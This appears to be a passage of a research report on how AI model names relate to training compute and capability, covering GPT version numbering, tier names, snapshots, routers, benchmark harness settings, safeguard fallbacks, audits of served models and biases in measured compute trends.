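The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 roughly fits this. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 67 times the figure OpenAI published for GPT-3, and the different layouts in the GPT-4 leaks give multiples from 54 to 108.

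The evidence for the half step comes from GPT-4.5. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, on Simon Willison's Weblog, quotes Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left a year earlier, as writing that the model "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4". Karpathy had early access to GPT-4.5 but gave no source for the number. Interconnects reached the same tenfold increase by assuming five times as many parameters and twice as much data, but warned that it had no released numbers to work from.

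OpenAI eventually stated the convention in a video published in April 2025, about six weeks after GPT-4.5 came out. In the video, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to three of the people who had trained the model. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) names them as Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, one speaker mentioned "the convention of each major number of GPT as a 100x increment", and Tootoonchian described the project as "aiming for another 10x jump".

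The rule is more than a guess by outsiders, but the remark was a loose one about past practice, gave no FLOP figures, and came after OpenAI had chosen the name. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5, which many people had expected as early as November 2023. If so, OpenAI may have settled on "4.5" only after seeing how the model turned out.

A full hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4 was hardly possible by then. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. GPT-4 reportedly took 25,000 A100 chips about three months to train. An H100 is about three times as powerful, so using 100 times the compute in the same time would have required roughly 800,000 H100s, more than OpenAI was estimated to have for all purposes.

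### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first whole-numbered GPT to use less than the model before it. OpenAI had not published a compute figure for either model, so Epoch AI based its judgment on what OpenAI had the time, data and incentive to do.

Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made scaling up post-training at least as useful as scaling up pre-training by the same factor, and far cheaper, because post-training started so small. Epoch AI gave an illustrative example in which GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The new methods could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training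 and the same $2 million of post-training, at about a ninth of the total cost.

This explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that reasoning training requires many experiments and a lot of specially made data, and that experiments take more time and compute on larger models. OpenAI was under pressure from rivals, especially Anthropic in coding, so it scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result in August.

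The conclusion depends heavily on that smaller base model. If GPT-5 were GPT-4.5 with reasoning training added, it would by definition have used more compute than GPT-4.5. Some people expected this. In a February 2025 roadmap, which Thompson reproduces, OpenAI described GPT-5 as a system that would integrate many of its technologies, including its reasoning model o3. The video *GPT 4.5 - not so much wow*, from the same month, anticipated that GPT-4.5 would be given o3's kind of training and released as GPT-5.

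The cost of running GPT-4.5 supports Epoch AI's account. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and that OpenAI hadn't decided whether to keep offering it to developers in the long term. A reasoning model writes many more tokens per answer, so one built on GPT-4.5 would have been very expensive to offer to hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI was unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

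Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. It also noted that if a larger model generated some of GPT-5's training data, an analyst could reasonably count part of that model's compute too.

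Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a post-training budget that starts at 1% of pre-training would match pre-training after eight months, and further growth would then require much larger total budgets. With big new data centres also coming, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

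### GPT-6 Astra and the old rule

That forecast was almost certainly right. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest training run. In a report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, OpenAI's Aidan Clark said it was the first time the company had "pre-trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", so the chip count applies to pre-training and not just to reinforcement learning. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 Blackwell chips would pass 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a reasonable estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, in about a month.

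OpenAI hasn't disclosed much else. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was a new pre-train and whether OpenAI was releasing the model's size or architecture. Brockman said the company was "not talking about the internal details" and moved on to the number of GPUs.

The table compares the old rule with the available estimates.

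| Model | Training compute by the rule | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.14 × 10^23, published |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 (starting point) | 2.1 × 10^25, estimated |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | about 2 × 10^26, estimated |
| GPT-5 | 2.1 × 10^27 | probably less than GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 × 10^28 | no reliable estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1 × 10^29 | 5.8 × 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^27, if it trained for 90 to 165 days |

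The rule requires between 120 and 360 times as much training compute as GPT-6 Astra used. The length of the training run is a guess, but no plausible length would close the gap. OpenAI's entire computing fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed about 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, and the rule requires 39 times that. Based on Astra's compute, the rule would give it a version number between 4.7 and 5.0.

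### Numbers, tiers, methods and suffixes

Most current model names combine several kinds of label, and only some of these have anything to do with size.

A generation number, as in GPT-6 or Gemini 4, marks a model's place in its developer's sequence. Tier names rank the models that a developer sells at the same time. Anthropic's main tiers are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which Nolan describes as three sizes, with Haiku the smallest and Opus the largest. Google's tiers include Flash and Pro, and Flash is the faster and cheaper of the two.

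OpenAI's names o1 and o3 refer to a method, reasoning, and their numbers count generations of reasoning models rather than of GPT. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5, it described pre-training and reasoning as "two approaches to scaling", and for a while it had a separate series for each. According to *GPT 4.5 - not so much wow*, o1 and o3 shared GPT-4o as their base model. If that's right, o3 had more reasoning training than o1 but not a larger base model.

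Suffixes are the least consistent. "Turbo" in GPT-4 Turbo came with a lower price and higher speed. "Pro" is a tier at Google, while at OpenAI it is both a subscription plan and part of a model name. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI offers "GPT-6 Astra Pro" to customers on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. The name alone doesn't establish that this is a larger model than Astra, though a reader who applied Google's meaning of "Pro" would assume so.

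### Sol, Terra, Luna and then Astra

With GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI introduced names that combine a generation number with a capability tier (Sol, Terra or Luna). It priced Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, Terra at half that, and Luna at $1 and $6. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with the two-month-old GPT-5.5 at half that model's price. A tier name therefore indicates a model's rank within its generation, but not how it compares with models from an earlier one.

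Astra was not among the three tiers. OpenAI introduced it in September with GPT-6, at $10 and $50, and the launch page refers to "Astra-class models", which suggests that OpenAI meant the name to last. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* ranks Astra above Sol, describing Astra as the frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model "for everyday work".

In June, OpenAI called Sol its flagship and described Terra as "for everyday work". Within about five months, Sol was second in the range, and OpenAI was applying Terra's earlier description to it. Sol could have dropped to second place without becoming smaller, because OpenAI had added a tier above it.

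Anthropic had done the same thing earlier in the year. Its leaked draft used the name Capybara for the tier above Opus, but the company released the model as Claude Mythos Preview, so customers never saw the name Capybara.

The draft is unusual because Anthropic compared sizes directly, but it compared Mythos with the Opus models that existed in March, the latest of which was Opus 4.6. The comparison doesn't establish that Mythos is larger than Claude Opus 5, which came later.

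These additions can mislead anyone who plots a tier over time. Opus was Anthropic's largest tier until early 2026, and Sol was OpenAI's top tier until September. An analyst who follows either name past those dates is no longer tracking the developer's largest or strongest model, and could mistake the tier's change in rank for a slowdown.

### What a name can reveal

People commonly use model names to infer release order, relative price, a shared base model and relative size. Each inference is correct in some cases.

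| Inference | When it usually works | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A higher number came out later | within one series | OpenAI released GPT-4.1 two months after GPT-4.5 |
| A higher tier or number costs more | between tiers on sale at the same time | GPT-4.5 cost more than GPT-6 Astra |
| Similar names share a base model | when the developer confirms it | GPT-5.5 came from a new pre-training run |
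| A higher tier or number is larger | between tiers that the developer describes as sizes | GPT-5 probably had a smaller base than GPT-4.5 |

Release order is the safest of these, but it isn't the order of training. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November with the older GPT-3.5 and didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023. Using a model's release date as its training date can therefore introduce an error of half a year or more, which matters when measuring how fast compute has grown.

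Price comparisons depend on which version of a model is meant. *GPT 4.5* lists GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, or 15 times GPT-4o's input price and 10 times its output price. Fortune put the multiples at 30 and 15. Both are correct, because OpenAI charged more for the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT than for the standard one. By the same list, GPT-4.5's input price was 7.5 times that of GPT-6 Astra, a model one and a half generations later by number.

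There is less evidence on shared base models because developers seldom discuss them. GPT-5.5 had the codename Spud, according to Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats* (2026), and an earlier episode, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, had covered "the 'Spud' pre-training run". So GPT-5.5 was a newly pre-trained model, even though its version number was only slightly higher than GPT-5.4's. By contrast, o1 and GPT-4o reportedly shared a base model, though their names have almost nothing in common.

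Version numbers don't reliably indicate gains in capability either. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists scores on one version of the Artificial Analysis index. Scores rose by 0.3 points from GPT-5.6 Sol (60.9) to GPT-6 Astra (61.2), and by 3.6 points from Claude Fable 5 (62.1) to Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7), even though the Claude version number changed by less. Astra's lead over Sol was much larger on other tests on the same page. It scored 41.4% to Sol's 18.1% on AutomationBench, and 64.6% to Sol's 22.4% on a set of scientific computing tasks.

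Fable's improvement doesn't show how Anthropic achieved it. A new decimal in the version number could mean a new pre-training run, more post-training on the same base, or a change in how much the model reasons before it answers. Under the old GPT rule, an increase of 0.1 would mean 58% more compute, but there is no reason to think Anthropic ever followed it.

Developers also skip and reuse names. In October 2024 Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. Users called it Claude 3.6 to distinguish it from the original, and Anthropic named its next version 3.7. There was never an official Claude 3.6, so a dataset entry under that name uses a nickname, and a single entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet merges two models.

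OpenAI has used the name "Codex" for two products. The first, in 2021, was a descendant of GPT-3 trained on code. The second, in 2025, was a coding agent that ran on much newer models. OpenAI has since also used the name for models, such as GPT-5.3-Codex. Someone who looks up the size of Codex may find the 2021 model's 12 billion parameters, which have no bearing on the later product.

### Forecasts about "GPT-6"

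A forecast about GPT-6 is partly a forecast about which model OpenAI will give that name. This caused practical difficulty in the spring of 2026, when AutoKaam, a small website, reported that "GPT-6", codenamed Spud, had completed pre-training. In mid-April Argus Report, another small site, wrote that OpenAI had not committed to calling Spud either GPT-5.5 or GPT-6. Spud became GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and OpenAI gave the name GPT-6 to a different model in September.

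Suppose someone had predicted in March that GPT-6 would come out by the end of June. The prediction turned out to be false, but it would have been true if OpenAI had named the model it released in that period GPT-6, as it was thought to be considering. The forecaster could have been completely right about OpenAI's technical progress and still have made a false prediction.

Reports about hardware didn't help to tell the two models apart. Argus Report said Spud was training on more than 100,000 H100s, which would make its chip count similar to GPT-6's. But Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, and OpenAI says that Astra was its first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Argus Report was probably wrong about both the type and number of chips.

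Epoch AI's forecast has a milder version of the same problem. Epoch predicted that "OpenAI's next flagship model ('GPT-6')" would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. In September 2025, "next flagship model" and "GPT-6" seemed to refer to the same model, but OpenAI then released several main models numbered between 5 and 6. The forecast was almost certainly correct if it refers to GPT-6 Astra, the model that got the name. But the next flagship model was one of the earlier releases, perhaps GPT-5.5, the first known to have a new pre-training run, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the forecast was correct for that model.

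A model's name can also depend on the result that a forecaster is trying to predict. If OpenAI saves whole numbers for models that impress it, "GPT-6 will be a big improvement" is a safer prediction than it looks, because a disappointing model would probably get a different name. Naming can affect predictions about scale too. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5, OpenAI would have given the name GPT-5 to its largest model so far if that model had performed better. Instead, it probably gave the name to a smaller one.

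Some people used "GPT-6" as a unit of scale, meaning a model of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP that would cost tens of billions of dollars and might arrive around 2028. The release of GPT-6 Astra doesn't refute such forecasts, because they were about a different model, but it makes them easy to misread. Quoting them clearly now requires giving the FLOP figure instead of the name.

Stating the compute directly removes the ambiguity but makes the forecast hard to check. "OpenAI will train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026" has a definite meaning, but estimates for GPT-6 Astra range from below to above that threshold, and OpenAI hasn't published the training duration needed to resolve the question. A forecast of the score of OpenAI's best model on a fixed version of a benchmark is precise and checkable, whatever the model is called, but it is about capability and can't replace a forecast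 about scale.

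## When one name covers several systems

The model name beside a benchmark score rarely identifies everything that produced the score. The developer may have revised the model since the test, or may sell it at several settings with very different results. The software around the model also affects its score, and sometimes a different model answers some of the questions.

### Snapshots and aliases

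Developers often update a model without renaming it. Each fixed version of the parameters is a snapshot, and many developers give snapshots dated labels, such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. They may also offer a shorter name, or alias, which they can later point at a newer snapshot.

ARC Prize's *Results*, a table from the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, lists two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash separately. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the September version scored 72.9% and the version labelled 1017, for 17 October, scored 78.1%. A record that used only the name "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" would hide this difference of about five points. The same table puts GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI sells as two models for different kinds of work, in one row with one score per test, presumably the higher of the two models' scores.

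Secondary trackers add more mistakes. AI Stats lists the same ARC-AGI-2 score, 52.9%, for "GPT 5.2" and "GPT 5.2 Chat". A note calls the second entry an "inferred alias" of the December 2025 snapshot, so the tracker seems to have copied the score on the assumption that both names refer to the same model. The original score came from a run at extra-high reasoning effort, which people using a chat version may never get. Nearby entries in the same list come from a model with tools, a model with a stated reasoning budget, and a test on public puzzles only.

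People have worried about unannounced changes to AI models since at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled some tasks quite differently in June than in March. OpenAI has long since replaced both models.

### Routers

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name in ChatGPT referred to a system of several models. A fast model answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model answered the harder ones. A router selected the model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests to think hard. Users who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of the models.

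If the router sends a share r of the questions to the reasoning model, the system's score is

score = r × (reasoning model's score) + (1 − r) × (fast model's score)

Suppose GPT-5's reasoning model would get 80% of a set of questions right and its fast model 50%. GPT-5 would score 59% if its router sent 30% of the questions to the reasoning model and 71% if it sent 70%, even though neither model had changed. OpenAI also kept training the router on how people used it, so the share sent to the reasoning model could drift. On launch day the router broke for several hours, and Altman said that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result.

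Developers who used the API could pick a model directly, so a benchmark score from the API described one of the models behind the name. A ChatGPT user might have been using a different one.

### One model, twelve scores

The best recent data on settings come from ARC-AGI-3, in which a model plays unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and each result on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* comes from one of two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features that the model's developer built to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

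GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's results table lists only the 100% score and doesn't name the harness. But Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score depended on a special setup.

For the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for every reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model computes before it acts:

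| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

All twelve scores are for "GPT-6 Astra". Changing the effort setting changes the score by 45 points with the standard harness but by about 3 with the adapter, so nobody can correct for effort without also knowing the harness.

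More reasoning effort doesn't always improve results. With the standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. This may be because the harness discards private reasoning after each move but keeps notes, and a model that doesn't reason privately has to put its thinking in the notes. The effort label is also a poor guide to total computation, since the standard run cost $49,791 with no reasoning and $26,098 at max effort.

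OpenAI promoted the 99.9% score, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compared it with the 62.7% score. ARC Prize had published both on launch day. The two scores differ in effort as well as harness, with the 99.9% coming from high effort and the 62.7% from max. At equal effort, the gap between harnesses is 36 points at max, 45 at high and 80 at low.

### Why the harness matters so much

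OpenAI had examined this in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at that time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol gradually lost its record of earlier moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

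Sol's official leaderboard score of 7.8% came from a different set of games. Someone who compared it with 38.3% would conclude that the two settings had raised the score fivefold, when on the same games they had tripled it.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI thinks tests should match the way customers use its models. A common minimal harness is better for ranking models, though it handicaps those trained on the assumption that they would keep their reasoning. The adapter is better for predicting what a customer's agent can do. ARC Prize now reports scores from both setups.

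Comparing scores from different setups can overstate progress. ARC Prize's results table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, a gain of 92 points in under two months. But the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapter. With the standard harness for both, the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was 55 points, which is still very large. The other 37 points of apparent progress came from the change of setup.

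Tools can change a test even more. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to model the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. It doesn't compare them with its human baseline, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

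The effort setting can change which company appears to be ahead. Mowshowitz notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at max effort, but at xhigh, one step down, the leading models tie at 62.

### Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic confirmed in its June 2026 announcement that Mythos 5 is "the same underlying model as Fable 5". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported this the same day, though presumably based on Anthropic's statement. A dataset of training runs should therefore count the pair once.

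The safeguards on Fable 5 are separate AI systems, called classifiers, that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic tells users when a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Requests are rerouted in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic says that in the rest Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5.

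That 5% is an average over customers' sessions, and the share can be very different on a benchmark. Anthropic set Fable 5 to pass most requests related to biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Suppose Fable 5 would score 90% on a test and Opus 4.8 would score 80%. Passing on 5% of the questions lowers the result to 89.5%, a drop too small to notice. On a biology test, 80% of the questions might be passed on, which would lower the result to 82%, and the score would mostly measure Opus 4.8.

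Customers can also have Fable 5 refuse flagged requests instead of passing them on. Anthropic used this blocking mode for its own cybersecurity evaluations, and Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks. The same parameters can therefore score near zero as Fable 5 with blocking, close to Opus 4.8 as Fable 5 with fallback, and much higher as Mythos 5.

Even the two names don't correspond to two configurations. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards. The announcement calls this version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. So "Mythos 5" can mean a version without cybersecurity safeguards or a version without biology and chemistry safeguards.

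The date of a test also matters. *Behold Mythos!* recounts that Fable 5 launched with a further safeguard for requests about building advanced AI. Without telling the user, Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals or applying a small amount of extra training. After heavy criticism, Anthropic switched to visible refusals and fallbacks. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on machine-learning research in its first days may have unknowingly measured a deliberately weakened model.

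### Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard

Anthropic explained the arrangement for Fable 5 in advance. Meta was less clear in April 2025, when it released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had earned this rank with an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, not the version that people could download.

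LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, and it changed its rules. The public version of Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard. Both versions presumably had the same architecture and number of parameters. If so, post-training alone accounts for the thirty places between them, and the public parameter count could not have helped anyone spot the difference.

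### Testing what a provider serves

Many companies host the same open-weight models, and a host can serve something cheaper under the same name. This might be a smaller model or a quantised version of the real one, with its parameters stored in fewer bits.

Because anyone can download the original, outsiders can check. In 2025, Gao and colleagues treated this as a two-sample problem, a standard task in statistics: given two sets of samples, decide whether they came from the same distribution. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, and calculates

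D = (average similarity within the host's answers) + (average similarity within the reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, and D is close to zero. To see how large D gets by chance, the tester can pool the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two new sets and recalculate D.

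Li reports that Gao and colleagues, using only about ten samples per prompt, found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's reference parameters. Quantisation, a software bug or a differently formatted prompt can also change the answers, so the result doesn't show that the hosts were cheating. A score from one host may therefore not hold for another, even when the model is open and its name is correct.

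Also in 2025, Cai and colleagues studied how to detect when a provider substitutes one model for another, and found quantisation especially hard to detect. According to Li, tests based on the text of the answers were right around 50% of the time, the same as guessing between two options.

Simple arithmetic explains the difficulty. To detect a difference δ in how often two systems give a particular answer, a tester needs roughly

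samples from each system ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the average frequency of that answer. If a substitute model gives an answer 30% of the time and the real one gives it 60% of the time, about 44 samples from each are enough. A well-quantised copy might give it 58% of the time, and detecting that from one prompt takes about 9,700 samples. Using many prompts reduces the number needed for each, but the total remains large. A provider that sends only a fifth of its traffic to the substitute makes δ five times smaller and the required sample 25 times larger.

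These audits also need a trusted copy to compare with, and outsiders don't have one for a closed model.

### Comparing models by their shared mistakes

Outsiders can still look for signs that two closed models share parameters. Li did this using the 400 obscure questions in tiers 5 and 6 of the set behind the knowledge-based size estimates. Two good models will share many correct answers even if they are unrelated. A shared wrong answer is stronger evidence, because two separate models that make up a founding year for the same small museum are unlikely to give the same one.

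For each pair of models, Li takes the questions that both got wrong without refusing, and calculates

similarity = (questions with the same wrong answer) / (questions both got wrong)

For pairs from different developers with at least ten shared failures, the median value is zero. Li treats a value of 0.30 or more, together with a large overlap in correct answers, as a sign that two models share a base. A value from 0.10 to 0.30 suggests that one model descends from the other or that they share an ancestor, and a value below 0.10 suggests separate training.

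The score is 0.56 between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and 0.52 between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 with reasoning. But it is below 0.10 for every step from GPT-5 to 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4, so Li concludes that the point releases look retrained. If that's right, each point release had a new or heavily altered base model, even though the version number rose by only 0.1. Li tested the models through an API, so the result doesn't show which of them ChatGPT's router was using.

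The evidence is thinner than those figures suggest. Li gives the similarity and the number of shared failures for several pairs, from which the number of matching answers follows:

| Pair | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 21 | 8 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 15 | 2 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 69 | 7 | 0.10 |
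| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 33 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5 | 48 | 1 | 0.02 |

The first row fits Anthropic's description of Opus 4.1 as a post-training update. But one more matching answer would have moved Opus 4.5 and 4.6 from "retrained" to "related". Each comparison between successive GPT-5 releases uses 11 to 48 shared failures. With no matches in 11 failures, the true match rate could still be as high as 24%, well inside the range that Li associates with a common ancestor.

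The low similarity between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro is a bigger problem for the conclusion. Li thinks the two models share a base and differ only in later training, yet their similarity is 0.10, barely above the cutoff. If post-training alone can lower similarity that much, a slightly lower value between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 is weak evidence of a new training run. Li acknowledges that the method can't distinguish between training from scratch and substantially changing the base.

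High values can also mislead. GPT-5 and Grok 4 score 0.38 even though they come from rival companies. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scores between 0.36 and 0.50 against four models, each from a different developer, which Li attributes to training on text written by other models. Models trained on the same synthetic data can make the same mistakes without sharing any parameters.

The cutoffs are also partly circular. Li based the 0.30 line on pairs such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, assuming that they share parameters, but OpenAI hasn't released the parameters needed to check this. The method is most convincing when a pair has dozens of shared failures and either almost none or more than half of them match. For pairs with match rates in between, it can help identify which ones to examine more closely.

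### What to record about a tested system

A usable record of a test needs at least six fields besides the model's name and score.

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | the full dated identifier, or the exact file for an open-weight model |
| Date | the days on which the test ran, as opposed to the model's release date |
| Effort | the name of the setting, with the tokens used and the cost |
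| Tools | web search, code execution and anything else the model could use, or "none" |
| Setup | the harness and its version, how it handles memory, the set of problems, and what happens to requests that safeguards flag |
| Provider | the company and API that served the model, with the numerical precision if known |

ARC Prize's account of GPT-6 Astra is better than most because it gives the reasoning effort, harness, set of games and cost for every run, but it doesn't give a dated snapshot or test dates. Users of a consumer product such as ChatGPT can't choose a snapshot, so the test date is the best available substitute.

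An evaluator who leaves fallback on should also report how many answers came from the fallback model. This is easy with Fable 5 because Anthropic announces each handover.

Saving a model's raw answers takes little effort and lets researchers check later whether the system behind the name has changed. They can send the same prompts again months later and run a two-sample test on the old and new answers. This works for closed models too, because the saved answers replace the trusted copy of the model that the test would otherwise need.

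## How missing data changes measured scaling trends

To measure how fast training compute is growing, an analyst needs a figure for every model on the trend, and for the leading closed models those figures are estimates. A single one can change the result. The growth rate between two models is

growth per year = (later compute ÷ earlier compute)^(1 ÷ years between them)

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, 1.96 years later. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and, based on benchmark scores, that training GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25. These estimates imply that training compute grew by a factor of 1.8 a year. If GPT-4.5 took ten times GPT-4's compute, as Karpathy wrote, the yearly factor was 3.2. Using the highest of the hardware estimates for GPT-4.5, 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP, it would be 6.0.

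Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the training compute of the largest runs has grown 4.6-fold a year over the long run. Spending on these runs has grown about threefold a year, and better chips and longer runs account for the rest. GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP to keep up with that trend. Depending on which estimate of its training compute is used, it was far behind the trend, somewhat behind it or ahead of it.

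Over five years, compute multiplies by 19 if it grows 1.8 times a year, by about 340 at 3.2 times a year, and by about 2,100 at 4.6 times a year. Extending the line from GPT-4 through the lower GPT-4.5 figure would put OpenAI's first 10^27 FLOP model in late 2029, while using the tenfold figure would put it in the middle of 2026.

A trend fitted to many models is less fragile, but it still depends most on the models at its ends, and the newest models usually have the worst data. Suppose an analyst fits a line to five models, released one a year, whose compute grows 4.6-fold each time. Recording the last model at a third of its true compute lowers the fitted growth to 3.7-fold a year. The same error in the middle model lowers the line but doesn't change its slope.

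Trends in parameter counts have the same weakness. Epoch AI described a tenfold increase from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to GPT-4's 1.8 trillion in two years and nine months, or about 2.3 times a year, but the GPT-4 figure comes from a leak. Whether the trend then reversed depends on GPT-4o's size, which analysts inferred from its price and speed.

### Missing figures at the frontier

Missing data has little effect on a measured trend if the gaps are random. Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023, and it checked whether the other 26 would change its forecasts of how many models will exceed a given amount of compute. Extrapolating the two counts gave 140 and 155 notable models in 2030, a small difference compared with the forecasts' other uncertainties. This is a fair check for a count, because every missing model affects it equally. It is less informative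 about the growth rate of the frontier, which depends on a few of the largest models, whose developers publish the least.

In a made-up example, two companies each train one model a year, using four times as much compute each time. The leader stops publishing after the second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's compute (10^25 FLOP) | 1 | 4 | 16, unpublished | 64, unpublished |
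| Follower's compute (10^25 FLOP) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Largest known | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

A line fitted to the bottom row shows growth of only 1.6 times a year. An analyst who tracked the follower alone would find the correct rate, but only because the two companies happen to grow equally fast.

Measured growth in the largest known training run has changed in a similar way. Grok 4 set the record in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which put growth since GPT-4 at 3.9 times a year. In September 2026, it was still the largest run for which Epoch AI had an estimate. Extending the measurement to that date lowers the growth rate to 2.5 times a year, even though there was no new information about either model.

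Leaving out models whose compute is unknown can make compute growth look too slow, but guessing their compute from their performance can make it look too fast. A leading model does not necessarily take a leading amount of compute. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less.

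### How random error flattens the link with capability

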